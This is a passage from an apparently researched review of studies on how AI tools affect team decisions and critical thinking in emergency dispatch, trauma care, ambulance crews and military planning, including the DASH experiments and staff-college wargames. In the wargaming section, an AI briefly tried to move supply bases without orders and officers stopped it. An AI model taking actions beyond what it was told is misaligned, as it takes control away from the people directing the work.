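Losses at each step compound. In an invented example, a team without the software would miss 20 important facts over a year. If the software surfaces 90% of them, the reader notices 70% of those and passes on 80%, and the team acts on 60%, the team gains 20 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.6, or about 6 facts. Software that surfaced every fact would raise that to 6.7, while getting the reader to notice 90% instead of 70% would raise it to 7.8. This illustrates why a system's accuracy is a poor guide to its effect on a team.

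### Searching and summarising

In *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025) tested the first two steps on soldiers taking a German master's degree in intelligence and security. They recruited 30 soldiers, who each worked alone and were randomly assigned to work with or without AI, and analysed the results of 29.

The task was to brief a military leader on the 2017 poison gas attack in Khan Shaykhun, Syria, using 50 news articles. About a third of the articles were useful, a third mentioned the attack in passing, and a third were unrelated. Participants had 25 minutes to answer factual and analytical questions, citing a source for each answer, and 5 minutes to judge how likely various claims were. The AI group could ask questions in ordinary language, read automatic summaries, and see names, places and dates highlighted. The control group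 had the same interface with a keyword search. Seven experienced military analysts supplied the reference answers. They had no time limit and took almost four hours on average.

| Measure | With AI | Without AI | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points for matching the experts' answers | 18.2 | 11.5 | 0.007 |
| Average distance from the experts' probability estimates | 0.85 | 1.04 | 0.047 |
| Average distance from the experts' confidence ratings | 1.09 | 1.04 | 0.639 |

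The AI group found more information and judged probabilities somewhat better, but was no more confident in its judgements. The advantage was clearest on questions with short factual answers, such as how many people were injured. The researchers detected no benefit on questions that required an argument.

The AI search failed on two trick questions for which the right answer was that there was nothing to report. One asked which other nations had taken part in the American air strike that followed the attack. None had, but the AI search gave a wrong answer. Nitzl and colleagues explain that the language model always finds some passage that could serve as an answer. This matters for a team's critical thinking because a good analyst notices when evidence is missing, and a search tool that always gives an answer makes this harder.

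They also suggest that AI saves time, because the experts took nearly four hours and the AI group took 30 minutes. The comparison doesn't support this, because the researchers limited both groups to 30 minutes. The experiment shows that analysts under time pressure can bring more correct facts to a staff meeting with AI, but it didn't test how their colleagues would interpret those facts.

### Why an accurate alert may change little

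An emergency dispatcher has far less time to consider the software's output. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) describes a randomised trial at Copenhagen's emergency medical service, where nurses and paramedics handle the calls. Software analysed each call and estimated, second by second, the probability that the patient's heart had stopped. When the estimate crossed a threshold, the system randomly either showed the dispatcher a prominent alert or suppressed it. Dispatchers could ignore an alert or respond by immediately sending an ambulance and a vehicle with a physician on board.

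The main analysis covered 654 calls in which the software suspected a cardiac arrest and a national registry later confirmed one.

| | Alert shown | Alert suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed cardiac arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 93.1% | 90.5% |
| Average time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Dispatcher began CPR instructions | 64.8% | 61.9% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Yet the software detected 85.0% of arrests across the 169,049 calls it processed, while dispatchers recognised 77.5%. On average, it also reached its threshold about 20 seconds before the dispatcher recognised the arrest.

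Part of the explanation is that dispatchers recognised 90.5% of these arrests without the alert, so following every alert could have added only 9.5 percentage points. Blomberg and colleagues had chosen their sample size assuming a 10-point difference, so the trial could easily have missed a real benefit of a few points.

False alerts are another part. Cardiac arrest is rare even among emergency calls, with 1,110 cases in the 169,049. The software correctly flagged about 944 of them (85.0%). It also wrongly flagged 2.6% of the other calls, which sounds low but comes to about 4,370. Only 18% of its alerts were therefore correct:

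944 ÷ (944 + 4,370) ≈ 0.18

When dispatchers suspected a cardiac arrest themselves, they were right 56% of the time. A dispatcher who has seen several false alerts in a row has good reason to trust her own judgment, but doing so can lead to deaths when the alert is right. In 22 of the 318 calls with a correct alert, the dispatcher never recognised the arrest.

The researchers estimated that acting on every alert in the trial would have identified 54 more cardiac arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances on full emergency responses, or about 28 for each additional arrest. A health service might reasonably accept this increase, since it would have raised the total number of ambulances dispatched by only 2.7%. But that decision is for the service's managers, and a dispatcher can't make it from a single alert during a call.

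The tool also did not explain how it reached its predictions, as *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out, so dispatchers had nothing to check. If it had displayed the caller's words about the patient's breathing, the dispatcher could have asked a follow-up question. But the trial did not establish why dispatchers ignored alerts, so it is unclear how much an explanation would have helped. Blomberg and colleagues regretted not having trained the dispatchers more. The same dispatchers took calls with and without alerts, so anything they learned from the alerts could have improved their performance in the control group.

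The trial's calls date from 2018 and 2019, so newer speech models may produce fewer false alerts. Even so, better detection would not by itself show that dispatching had improved. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, a 2025 review, notes that dispatchers miss up to a quarter of cardiac arrests and supports its case for AI with a retrospective analysis of 108,607 Copenhagen calls. Such an analysis can show that the software would have been right, but not that a dispatcher would have acted on its alert.

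### Prompts that a whole trauma team can see

In Copenhagen the alert appeared on one person's screen, whereas an earlier trial at a Melbourne hospital displayed its prompts on the wall. That trial, reported in *Trauma resuscitation errors and computer-assisted decision support* (Fitzgerald, Cameron and colleagues, 2011), covered the first 30 minutes of treatment for severely injured adults, when the team faced a critical decision every 72 seconds.

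The system used fixed rules rather than machine learning. AHRQ PSNet's *Algorithm-Based Decision Support System Guides Trauma Staff During Initial Treatment* (2021), a summary on a US patient-safety website, describes how it worked. Monitors supplied the patient's vital signs automatically, and a nurse entered other findings. More than 40 treatment algorithms turned these data into prompts, such as a reminder to roll the patient over and examine the back. The prompts appeared in order of urgency on a large overhead screen that everyone could read. If the team ignored one, a menu appeared for entering the reason. This distinguishes prompts the team rejected from prompts nobody noticed, a difference that was unclear with the Copenhagen alerts.

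The trial compared 435 patients treated with the prompts and 436 treated at the same time without them. Errors averaged 2.13 per patient with the prompts and 2.30 without (P = 0.04), or about one fewer error for every six patients. Another 300 patients treated before the trial averaged 2.53 errors. The rate of aspiration pneumonia, an infection caused by inhaling foreign material, was 2.5% with the prompts and 5.3% without.

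This trial counted departures from the treatment algorithms as errors, so the main result is that teams followed the algorithms more closely when a screen displayed them. This helps when the algorithms are right, and the lower pneumonia rate suggests that patients benefited. The result isn't evidence that the teams got better at questioning their assessment. The hospital made the system mandatory for major trauma in November 2008 and, according to AHRQ PSNet, had used it in 35,000 resuscitations by 2018.

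Sarcevic, Marsic and Burd (2012) also make a theoretical argument for shared displays. Their paper, *Teamwork errors in trauma resuscitation*, sorts team errors into failures of communication, vigilance, interpretation and management, and proposes displaying key information to help the team think together. A reminder on a wall can catch a lapse of vigilance, but it may do little about bad communication, which is a large part of the problem. *Breaking the silence*, a review of ten years of trauma case conferences, identified 130 potential errors. Communication errors were the most frequent type, with 29, while only 12 were deviations from established algorithms. Some of the communication errors involved loud, incomprehensible talk and unclear responsibilities during emergency chest surgery.

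A newer trauma system, TraumaFlow, gives its prompts to one doctor on a tablet. Bruckelt, Neumann and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical evaluation of a computer-assisted decision support and documentation system*, followed 30 real cases at a German trauma centre, in which 18 junior doctors used the tablet. It too applies treatment guidelines. The lead researcher watched the teams and recorded 74 prompts that addressed something the team had not done or that conflicted with what it was doing:

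- The team acted on 37% of them, for example by placing a second intravenous line, and might otherwise have missed these steps.
- It neither carried out nor discussed 47%. The most common was a prompt to give tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, which teams left out in 10 cases where it may have been appropriate.
- The other 16% were inappropriate for the patient, such as immobilising the neck when there was no sign of a neck injury.

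The middle group is the most troubling. A doctor may have silently judged that the drug was unnecessary, or may have been too busy to look at the tablet, and the rest of the team would not have known that the question had come up. An overhead monitor might have worked better, but the Melbourne and German studies differ in too many ways to show whether it would. Bruckelt and colleagues found more complete records with TraumaFlow than with paper alone (82% of items against 74%) and no difference in workload, but they developed the system themselves and did not randomise their study.

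### When nobody can confirm what the AI reports

Even when every member hears a new fact, the team may not use it. In *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?*, Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues (2025) gave 215 students in 81 teams a hidden-profile task to study whether teams use the facts their members hear.

The students played members of an airline committee choosing a pilot from four candidates. The best candidate, Gamma, had seven good attributes and three bad ones, while each of the others had four good and six bad. But most of Gamma's good attributes and the others' bad ones were each known to only one member, so most members were expected to prefer someone else at first. The students memorised their own facts and then talked face to face for up to half an hour. Some teams could also consult "Alex", a chatbot based on GPT-3.5, under one of two arrangements.

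In the first setup, three people worked with an AI that had all the facts and recommended the candidate Gamma. In the second, two people worked with an AI that had only the facts a third member would have had. Those facts were true but incomplete, so the AI recommended a wrong candidate. Nobody told the teams how much of the information the AI had.

| | Three people, no AI | Three people, fully informed AI | Two people, partly informed AI |
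|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 25 | 28 | 28 |
| Teams that chose Gamma | 28% | 68% | 29% |
| Unshared facts that came up | 39% | 79% | 58% |
| Shared facts that came up | 58% | 82% | 86% |

The fully informed AI more than doubled the success rate. It brought unshared facts into the discussion and made people's first preferences less influential. Nine of the 28 teams still chose the wrong candidate when their AI had the right answer, so the teams and AI did not achieve complementarity by the test introduced earlier.

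The partly informed AI also led teams to mention more facts than teams without AI did, but their decisions were no better. These teams discussed the AI's unshared facts intensively, asked it to repeat its information, and questioned its answers more often than teams with the fully informed AI did. They still mostly chose what a human member had already preferred. All eight teams that chose Gamma included someone who had preferred it from the start.

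Zercher and colleagues attribute this to a lack of social validation, meaning confirmation by another person. When the fully informed AI listed a fact about Gamma, at least one member had memorised it and could confirm it, but nobody could confirm the facts that only the partly informed AI held. Recordings suggest that such facts surprised people and made them doubt the AI's information in general. Participants also rated the partly informed AI as less trustworthy than the fully informed one (3.21 against 3.47 on a five-point scale).

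This result complicates the hope that AI will supply what a team does not know. Teams most need information that none of their members has, but that is also the information they are least able to confirm. An intelligence officer would face the same problem with a system that reports an enemy movement no one else has seen.

The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. The partly informed AI also recommended the wrong candidate, so its users had good reason to distrust its advice. Their mistake was to distrust its facts as well, which were true. A cleaner test would give two groups the same correct recommendation and vary only whether a member could confirm the facts behind it. The University of Mannheim's *AI as a Team Member* (2026) overstates the finding by saying that people trust AI-generated information only if they can verify it against their own knowledge. Of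 the teams with the partly informed AI that the researchers could analyse, 41% accepted its recommendation.

The experiment also shows that how much a team questions the AI is a weak sign of critical thinking, because the teams that questioned it most did not scrutinize their own preferences as closely. Zercher and colleagues recommend checking AI information against original sources as well as against what team members know. For the intelligence officer, this would mean opening the report or image behind the claim, which takes time that an ambulance crew may not have.

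### Awareness spread across an ambulance crew

In *From 911 to Hospital*, Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) studied how ambulance crews keep each other informed now and how they expect AI to affect this. They interviewed 25 emergency medical technicians and paramedics across the United States in June and July 2025. The one-on-one interviews lasted 22 to 63 minutes and covered the participants' work, equipment, and hopes and worries about AI. Two researchers coded the transcripts for recurring themes.

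In the clinicians' accounts, no one knows the whole situation. The caller can see the patient but may be panicking, and the dispatcher turns the call into a category and some notes. One clinician had arrived at several calls for abdominal pain to find the patient in full cardiac arrest. At the scene, firefighters who arrived first tell the crew what they found. One crew member then examines and treats the patient while the other talks to the family, and both watch for danger. At the hospital, the crew has to recall and pass on what it has learned.

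Situation awareness in such a team requires each member to have only the information for their own role. Several roles need some of the same information, such as a patient's falling blood pressure. People who regularly work together often maintain this shared information with very few words, by reading each other's non-verbal signals.

The system loses information at every handover. Nineteen of the 25 participants said information was distorted on its way from caller to crew, and one compared it to "a game of telephone". A good transcript of the original call could help, because the crew would no longer depend on a colleague's summary of a summary. Participants suggested transcription themselves, along with automatic logging of events, dose calculations and checks on their own work.

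They were also worried about what AI would do to their work:

- **Accuracy.** Nineteen feared errors and invented information, especially when the sound or lighting at a scene is bad.
- **Extra work.** Fifteen thought that using AI could add to their mental load or draw attention away from the patient.
- **Missing context.** Thirteen doubted that software could pick up a patient's demeanour or the feel of a dangerous room.
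- **Privacy and law.** Thirteen were unsure how AI would handle patient data, and nine asked who would be liable for a bad recommendation.
- **Loss of judgement.** Eleven feared losing professional control. One paramedic said that crews would become "bodies that move other bodies around".

Hou and colleagues connect these fears to awareness of the situation. A paramedic who lets software monitor the vital signs may notice a change later than one who monitors them herself. If the software then recommends a step without showing the trend behind it, she may know what to do next but not how the patient's condition is changing. Her partner, who has seen neither the screen nor the trend, knows even less.

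The study ends with five design principles.

| Principle | Example |
|---|---|
| Support thinking that is spread across the team, without centralising it | Show vital-sign trends to the whole crew, and keep radio and phone as separate channels |
| Strengthen all three parts of situation awareness | Use sound so that eyes stay on the patient, show the reasons for an assessment, and display trends |
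| Preserve professional autonomy | Offer advice that clinicians can override, and reduce it as they gain experience |
| Adapt to how much attention people can spare | Give no prompts that need evaluation during a cardiac arrest, and more suggestions on calm calls |
| Plan for poor connections and failures | Keep core functions working offline, and tell the crew when one is unavailable |

The first principle addresses the loss of overheard information, which is easy to miss. A radio message reaches everyone on the channel, including people the sender was not thinking of. If an AI system instead sends each person only what their role seems to require, the messages may be shorter and clearer, but a firefighter will no longer overhear that the patient is getting worse. The Navy's display reduced exchanges of raw data without any apparent harm, but the officers were sitting in the same room.

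The fourth principle is harder to reconcile with the trauma studies. Silence during the most serious emergencies protects attention, but people also forget steps during them, and the Melbourne teams made fewer errors with prompts on the wall. Hou and colleagues themselves recommend alerts for overlooked details when a crew is likely to have tunnel vision. A designer would have to decide which omissions are serious enough to justify an interruption, and couldn't determine that from interviews.

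Nobody has yet tested the proposed principles. The interviews mostly concerned hypothetical AI, and few participants used AI during emergencies. Nearly half the sample were basic-level technicians with an average of about two and a half years' experience. The participants' fears are evidence of what crews value and where they might resist a tool, but not of how often a deployed tool would cause the harms described.

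### How little disaster research tests in real operations

Disaster research has the same gap between building systems and observing teams. In *Human-AI Use Patterns for Decision-Making in Disaster Scenarios*, Domfeh and Dancy (2025) reviewed 51 peer-reviewed studies. They looked for work with practical or empirical evidence and tried to exclude purely theoretical papers, but some of the work they discuss is mainly conceptual, including a framework for combining AI with expert judgement and a model of AI in emergency logistics.

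The numbers reported in the studies often describe only the software's performance. One system classified disaster videos from YouTube with up to 73% accuracy, and a review of machine learning in disaster management reported 99% accuracy for detecting wildfires. DisasterResponseGPT uses a large language model to produce response plans within seconds for people to check. These results concern the first of the four steps and don't show whether an emergency manager would notice the output, pass it on or change a plan because of it.

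The AIDR platform combined human volunteers with machine learning to sort Twitter messages during the response to an earthquake in Pakistan. It scored 80% on a measure of how reliably a classifier ranks relevant messages above irrelevant ones. This test used data from a real disaster, but it measured sorting rather than people's decisions. Rastogi and colleagues measured decisions in experiments on how much time people need to reject a wrong AI prediction. Participants disagreed with wrong predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25.

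Domfeh and Dancy call for rigorous evaluation in real-world conditions. In a flood control room, that would mean recording which warnings appeared, who saw them, whom they told and what the team changed. Evaluators would then compare these records with those from similar shifts without the software.

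## How AI-proposed courses of action change military planning

Software that proposes a course of action gives the staff an answer to the question they met to settle, not just more facts. Officers who get that answer in ten seconds have more time to criticise it, but they may have skipped the work that would have taught them enough about the problem to do so.

### How a staff plans and where AI enters

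*Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025) describes an operational planning team as a temporary group of officers from operations, intelligence, logistics, communications and other fields, formed to solve one planning problem. Procedures differ slightly among the US services, but the main steps are much the same.

| Step | What the staff does | What AI has done in trials |
|---|---|---|
| Mission analysis | Works out the tasks, limits, facts, assumptions and risks, and restates the mission in a sentence | Pulled tasks and limits out of long orders and drafted the briefing |
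| Developing courses of action | Devises different ways to achieve the mission | Generated options, sometimes hundreds for one problem |
| Wargaming | Plays each option against an opponent in turns of action, reaction and counteraction | Estimated losses, fuel use and enemy reactions |
| Comparison and decision | Weighs the options, after which the commander chooses | Proposed criteria for the comparison |
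| Writing orders | Turns the decision into instructions for units | Written first drafts |

Mission analysis is only partly clerical work. If an order tells a brigade to seize a bridge, for example, the staff has to notice that this means clearing mines from the approach road, that the plan assumes the bridge can carry tanks, and that the commander needs to know by midnight whether it can. If nobody writes down the assumption about the bridge, every later course of action may depend on it without anyone realising.

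*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 language models on this step. Planning experts wrote ten fictional crises, each with ten to twelve documents, and 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements for the models' briefs. The best model met 62% of the requirements. Across all the models, briefs included 58% of the required points stated outright in a single document, 49% of those that the model had to assemble from several facts, and 33% of the judgements that it had to infer. One such judgement was that protecting civilians now was in tension with preparing for a possible change of regime later. The models did worst at identifying what the commander still needed to know (31%).

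About 60% of the failures were omissions. Each brief also contained three to five of the mistakes that the experts had listed in advance, such as treating a moderately confident attribution as a confirmed fact. Omissions are harder for an officer to catch than these mistakes because they leave nothing on the page to check. A content filter also cut off one leading model mid-sentence on nine briefs.

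No human staff wrote briefs for comparison, so the scores don't show whether officers would have done better. Another language model graded the briefs, although its grades agreed with the majority of four planners more closely than the planners agreed with each other.

### Does faster drafting leave more time for criticism?

In an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, three captains from the 101st Airborne Division argue that AI gives a commander and staff more "cognitive time" to understand the problem, picture the fight and weigh the risks. Their brigade staff used AI during an exercise at the Joint Readiness Training Center in Louisiana. At one point the lead plans officer talked through a defensive operation at a map for twenty minutes while the intelligence and fire support officers added details. Thirty minutes later, an AI tool had turned the transcript into a first draft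 of the brigade's order. The staff produced three complete orders during the exercise, each in about 23 hours, which the captains consider much faster than most brigades manage under similar pressure.

This staff kept AI out of the central decision. The plans officer, the operations officer and the commander developed the courses of action themselves, at the map. The staff used AI tools to extract tasks from the higher headquarters' order, draft documents and keep them consistent as the plan changed. The brigade's executive officer also had an AI tool generate hard questions and took them to a staff meeting. One question was what would happen to the artillery plan if the main attack broke through thirty minutes early. Using AI this way supports the team's critical thinking directly, because the officers have to answer the questions themselves.

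The drafts contained wrong unit names, reversed phase lines (map lines that mark a unit's progress), map references that were not in the original order, and travel times that were off by thirty to sixty minutes. According to the captains, the section chiefs caught these errors because they refused to treat the drafts as already checked. The officers had also built the plan themselves and knew what the drafts should contain, which probably helped. The captains' account is favourable but limited, because they had no comparable brigade without AI, no count of missed errors, and no record of how the staff spent the hours saved.

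Faster drafting might produce less complete briefings, as an experiment at the US Army Command and General Staff College, which trains mid-career officers, illustrates. Small Wars Journal's *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026) reports that 14 students took about five hours to complete a mission analysis in the usual way, while two students using a set of AI agents took two hours, including one hour setting up the agents. The work totalled roughly 70 officer-hours without AI and 4 with it. The organisers rated the AI briefing as 60% equivalent to the human one, or 90% excluding slides that relied heavily on maps and diagrams. The AI stated the problem and the mission more clearly than the students did, but its briefing lacked a risk assessment, which the organisers attributed to gaps in their instructions.

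This rating uses the human briefing as the standard, so a useful point that only the AI had made would not have raised the score. It also measures only the document. Fourteen officers read the order and discussed it with each other under the conventional method, compared with two under the AI method. If the enemy then did something unexpected, the larger group would have more people who knew the reasons for the plan. The experiment did not test what either group understood afterwards.

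The organisers accept much of this objection. They agree that junior officers could lose skills by handing the analysis to AI, and that a coherent text can hide unresolved priorities that a human staff would expose through "friction and debate". They reply that human checking and good training reduce these dangers, and that officers relieved of routine work can concentrate on framing the problem creatively. That is possible, but the experiment provides no evidence for or against it.

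The two sides may be right about different kinds of work. An officer learns little about the enemy by updating twelve documents after a timetable change, but she may learn a great deal by listing the tasks an order implies. The disagreement is partly about which work builds understanding and partly about what a staff does with the time it saves.

### The Air Force's DASH experiments

Most published figures on how much time AI can save come from the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. At these two-week events in Las Vegas, software teams build prototype tools, and battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during combat, try them in simulated fights.

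The first event, in 2025, tested a function called "perceive actionable entity", according to an account from Joint Base San Antonio. The tools recommended actions a crew could take against a target. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that the Air Force claimed a seven-fold increase in speed with no more mistakes than people made. However, according to ExecutiveGov (2025), the battle managers worked through one scenario with their existing tools and then a similar one with the prototypes. Practice from the first scenario could account for part of the improvement.

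In July 2025, the DASH 2 experiment moved on to choosing the best available weapon for a target, using tools built by six companies and one military team. According to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), the software made recommendations in under ten seconds, generated 30 times more options than teams without it, and was about as accurate as people. Two of the companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour.

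Major General Robert Claude, who works on the programme, gave Breaking Defense and other outlets a more cautious account. He said that people had taken about 16 minutes to produce three courses of action, while the AI had produced ten in about eight seconds, but that some of the AI's plans were not completely viable. The errors were subtle, such as failing to choose the right kind of sensor for the weather. This doesn't necessarily contradict the official claim about accuracy, since people make mistakes too.

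Subtle errors take time to find, and none of the headline times include that work. If an expert needed two minutes to check each of the ten options, checking would take 20 minutes, longer than people took to write three plans of their own. Longer lists would take even more checking. One DASH 2 tool gave valid recommendations 70% of the time, although a single adjustment would have raised that to over 90%. At 70%, a list of 300 options would include 90 that don't work. A crew in a hurry would look at the top few and rely on the software's ranking for the rest.

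Battle managers from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom took part in DASH 3 in September 2025, which required complete courses of action, including supporting aircraft, fuel, routes and timing. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an official Air Force article, that the AI tools produced plans in under a minute, and that 97% of the best tools' plans were viable and tactically valid. People took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met the same standard. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some of the AI's plans as "about 80% solutions" that gave crews a starting point.

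A larger event in May 2026, called MASH, linked three kinds of tool in sequence. The first recommended actions, the second matched weapons to them, and the third built full courses of action. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* quotes Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, as saying that his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking a week earlier and could now complete five or six. During that week, the developers had improved the tools and his team had practised. In July, DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) quoted Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, as saying that analysis was still under way and that early trends showed much faster decisions. He gave no figures for the quality of the plans.

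Linking tools in this way allows an error in one to carry through to the next. If each of three tools were right 90% of the time, and a later tool could not repair an earlier mistake, the whole chain would be right 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, of the time. Crews could catch errors along the way, but only if they stopped to examine the intermediate results, which would use up some of the time the tools saved.

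Another DASH followed in July 2026, with a crew led by a Space Force officer and scenarios in which the rules of engagement could change partway through. In Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Elizabeth Frost, who led the work for the Air Force Research Laboratory, says that operators have more mental capacity to spare when people and software work together well. The article includes no numbers. Ohlund plans to give crews more ambiguous problems, with trade-offs to weigh and no perfect answer. Such problems would test judgement better than matching a weapon to a target does.

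### What the 97% and 48% can support

The DASH 3 result is the strongest published claim that AI plans better than military professionals, but Ohlund himself qualified it heavily in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers had deliberately given people problems outside their normal training. Most were used to air operations, but the problems also involved space, cyber and naval forces, and included protecting a disabled ship and investigating a strange electromagnetic signal. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People and software received the same unclassified data, about 20 pages long, which the people had to remember under time pressure. The company behind the 97% result had reformatted the data's spreadsheets and guidance documents so that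 its software could read them.

A real war will also put officers in unfamiliar situations, where software that stores every missile's range would be useful. But the result is weak evidence of how the same officers would do on familiar problems with their own data. Organisers also introduced the effects of simulated weather by hand, for instance by announcing that an airfield had closed, so the test did not fully cover the kind of detail that the DASH 2 tools had got wrong.

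Another problem is that the comparison sets the best software against typical people. If seven tools were equally good, and luck and the choice of problems shifted each one's score by about ten points (one standard deviation), the highest score would average 13 or 14 points above the tools' true level. Luck on that scale could not explain the whole gap between 97% and 48%, but a commander deciding whether to buy such software still needs to know how the middle and worst tools did. The Air Force's article omits those results, the number of plans the organisers scored, and the best human crew's performance.

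The most important missing figure is the share of good plans among those that crews chose with the software's help. The 97% describes the software's recommendations, and the 48% describes plans people made without it. The missing share is needed to calculate complementarity, the gain from combining people and software. The share could be below 97% if crews rejected good plans, or above it if they spotted the bad ones.

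Even that figure would measure the quality of the options, not the team's critical thinking, because a team that accepted a sound plan without discussion would score as well as one that tested the plan's assumptions.

The Air Force's 711th Human Performance Wing, which studies how people work with military technology, recorded performance, workload and "teaming dynamics" in DASH 2, according to the Department of War. A photograph caption in Air Combat Command's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (2026) describes the wing's specialists analysing operators' workload on 22 July 2026. But the official accounts of these events, which are press releases from an organisation developing the software, don't include workload scores, counts of how often crew members challenged each other, or records of how crews redistributed tasks. For now, the accounts are reasonable evidence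 that AI generates usable options very quickly, but they provide only weak evidence about how it affects the teams that use it.

### Wargaming with AI at the Army's staff college

Staffs that save time on each step may use it to do more steps. On 12 November 2025, two groups of 16 student officers at the Command and General Staff College used AI to wargame their plans for a campaign in the Indo-Pacific. *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College*, a Small Wars Journal article by organisers and participants, reports that the groups completed nine full turns in under three hours. Teams without AI completed at most two in the same time, and many only one.

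In each turn, the staff entered its units' locations, tasks and purposes in a spreadsheet, and an officer submitted them to the AI. It returned 800 to 1,200 words on losses, new positions, supplies and intelligence, and suggested what the commander needed to find out. The officers discussed the result for 60 to 90 seconds, corrected it where necessary and began the next turn. In the sixth turn, the AI identified a serious fuel shortage that the logistics planners had not noticed at a staging base.

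Playing more turns can reveal problems like this one, since a shortage that builds up over several moves may never appear in a wargame that stops after one. The article also reports that the AI-supported officers identified 40% more risks and possible developments. It doesn't explain who counted them or whether they mattered, and groups that play more turns will naturally encounter more risks. The reported five-fold increase in output is also uncertain, because the two groups played nine turns in total. If they played separately, each averaged four and a half, a little over twice as many as the fastest conventional teams.

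The short discussions are harder to interpret. At an ordinary reading speed of about 240 words a minute, an 800-word result takes more than three minutes to read. The officers may have read it before they met, or divided it among the sections, but a 90-second discussion leaves little time to dispute it. Still, they intervened repeatedly, raising the enemy's lethality when the AI underestimated missile salvos and stopping it from moving supply bases without orders. The organisers conclude that officers exercised judgement more often than in an ordinary wargame, but the article includes no record of the discussions in either kind of wargame to support this.

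Small Wars Journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making* describes a separate trial at the college in which officers questioned an AI's prediction. In one turn, three friendly companies had to pin down more than five enemy companies. The AI predicted that the friendly force would keep 75% of its combat power while the enemy fell to 40%. The staff thought this was too optimistic and asked for the reasoning. The prediction was based on aircraft and artillery being fully effective, while the officers had assumed, without saying so, that they would contribute little. When the staff reran the turn with weak air and artillery support, the friendly force fell to 55%.

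The exchange exposed an unstated assumption, which is what team critical thinking should do. But it began with the officers' doubt, which they could have only because they already had an idea of how such a fight usually goes. The rerun showed that the model responded consistently to different inputs, which is weaker than the organisers' conclusion that it proved the AI's logic sound. It did not show whether three companies would really survive such a fight. The same trial also gives grounds for caution, because the AI consistently favoured friendly forces when the staff described their side's actions in great detail.

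### Planners who consult the AI and planners who consult each other

The Marine Corps Command and Staff College gave a small number of students access to a language model in four of its five planning exercises in 2024 and 2025, and let them decide when to use it. Chapa and Cantu, a faculty member and a graduate, used surveys and the vendor's usage data to study what the students did. Students used the tool most during mission analysis, when they were trying to widen their range of ideas, and less in later steps. Those who kept using it reported better answers, though they may simply have been the more skilled or enthusiastic users.

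Students also used the AI more when they worked outside their own field. An artillery officer was much keener to consult it when the exercise made him a logistics or information planner. This makes sense because a newcomer can quickly learn the basics from a general model, but it also means that people relied on the AI most where they were least able to recognise a bad answer. In a full staff, an experienced logistics officer could check its answers, but the small teams early in the year often had to fill such posts with people from other specialities.

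Students often asked each other instead of the model when they could. Chapa and Cantu regard this as an obstacle to adoption, and recommend requiring planning teams to compare their work with the AI's at set points, such as the risk assessment. But the students' preference may have been good for the team's critical thinking, because debating a question with a colleague, unlike a private exchange with a chatbot, lets both people discover what the other knows. The study did not measure whether the discussions or the AI's answers led to better plans, so it can't show how much of one a team should give up for the other.

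### When a flawed plan comes first

Asking an AI for a plan early can lead a team to spend time on a flawed one. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a wargame at the US Army War College on 18 July 2025 in which one team had Donovan, a planning assistant from Scale AI running GPT-4o. The organisers discouraged the team from using it at first. Once they allowed it, the team immediately asked it for a solution. The plan looked reasonable but ignored limits on resources. The players discovered this after thirty minutes, and one of them still defended the plan, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf think the team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

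They call the effect anchoring, meaning that a first suggestion fixes people's starting point and they do not move far enough away from it. Their advice is to think about a problem before showing it to the AI. This fits the experience of the 101st Airborne's staff, whose officers developed their courses of action before the AI wrote anything up. It conflicts in part with Chapa and Cantu's wish to bring AI into the initial mission analysis, although a team could satisfy both by writing its own analysis first and comparing it afterwards. None of these trials compared the two orders of work directly. (A later section considers whether planners who consult the same model also begin to reason alike.)

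In another War College exercise, on 1 July 2025, student strategists developed a response to a Chinese cyberattack. Neither the students nor the AI tool Donovan mentioned Taiwan. Wilcox and Metcalf infer that the design of generative AI prevents it from reasoning about situations without precedent. One exercise with a model that is now out of date is too little to establish that, especially as the students missed Taiwan too. The models in MA-Bench made a third of the judgements that no document stated, so they can make this kind of inference, though poorly. The warning is still useful, because a team that asks an AI to look for gaps may treat a failure to find any as evidence that there are none.

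Wilcox and Metcalf also report that in earlier trials with officers from US Army North, language models were unreliable at calculation, reasoning about geography, and retaining material beyond the length of text they can process at once. The staff college's wargame organisers used probability tables and a numbered map grid to work around similar weaknesses. Wilcox and Metcalf describe their own wargame evidence as anecdotal, and most of the enthusiastic accounts from the other colleges are anecdotal too.

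### A controlled test with ten civilians

The company CAE and the British government's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory ran a more controlled experiment, but its participants were far less like real military planners. In *Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making*, Price, Coutino and colleagues (2025) tested ten CAE employees, none of whom reported any military experience. Each worked alone to protect a simulated site, using a drone, a patrol boat, a security guard, an armed unit and an emergency vehicle to investigate and resolve possible threats, which included intruders and false alarms.

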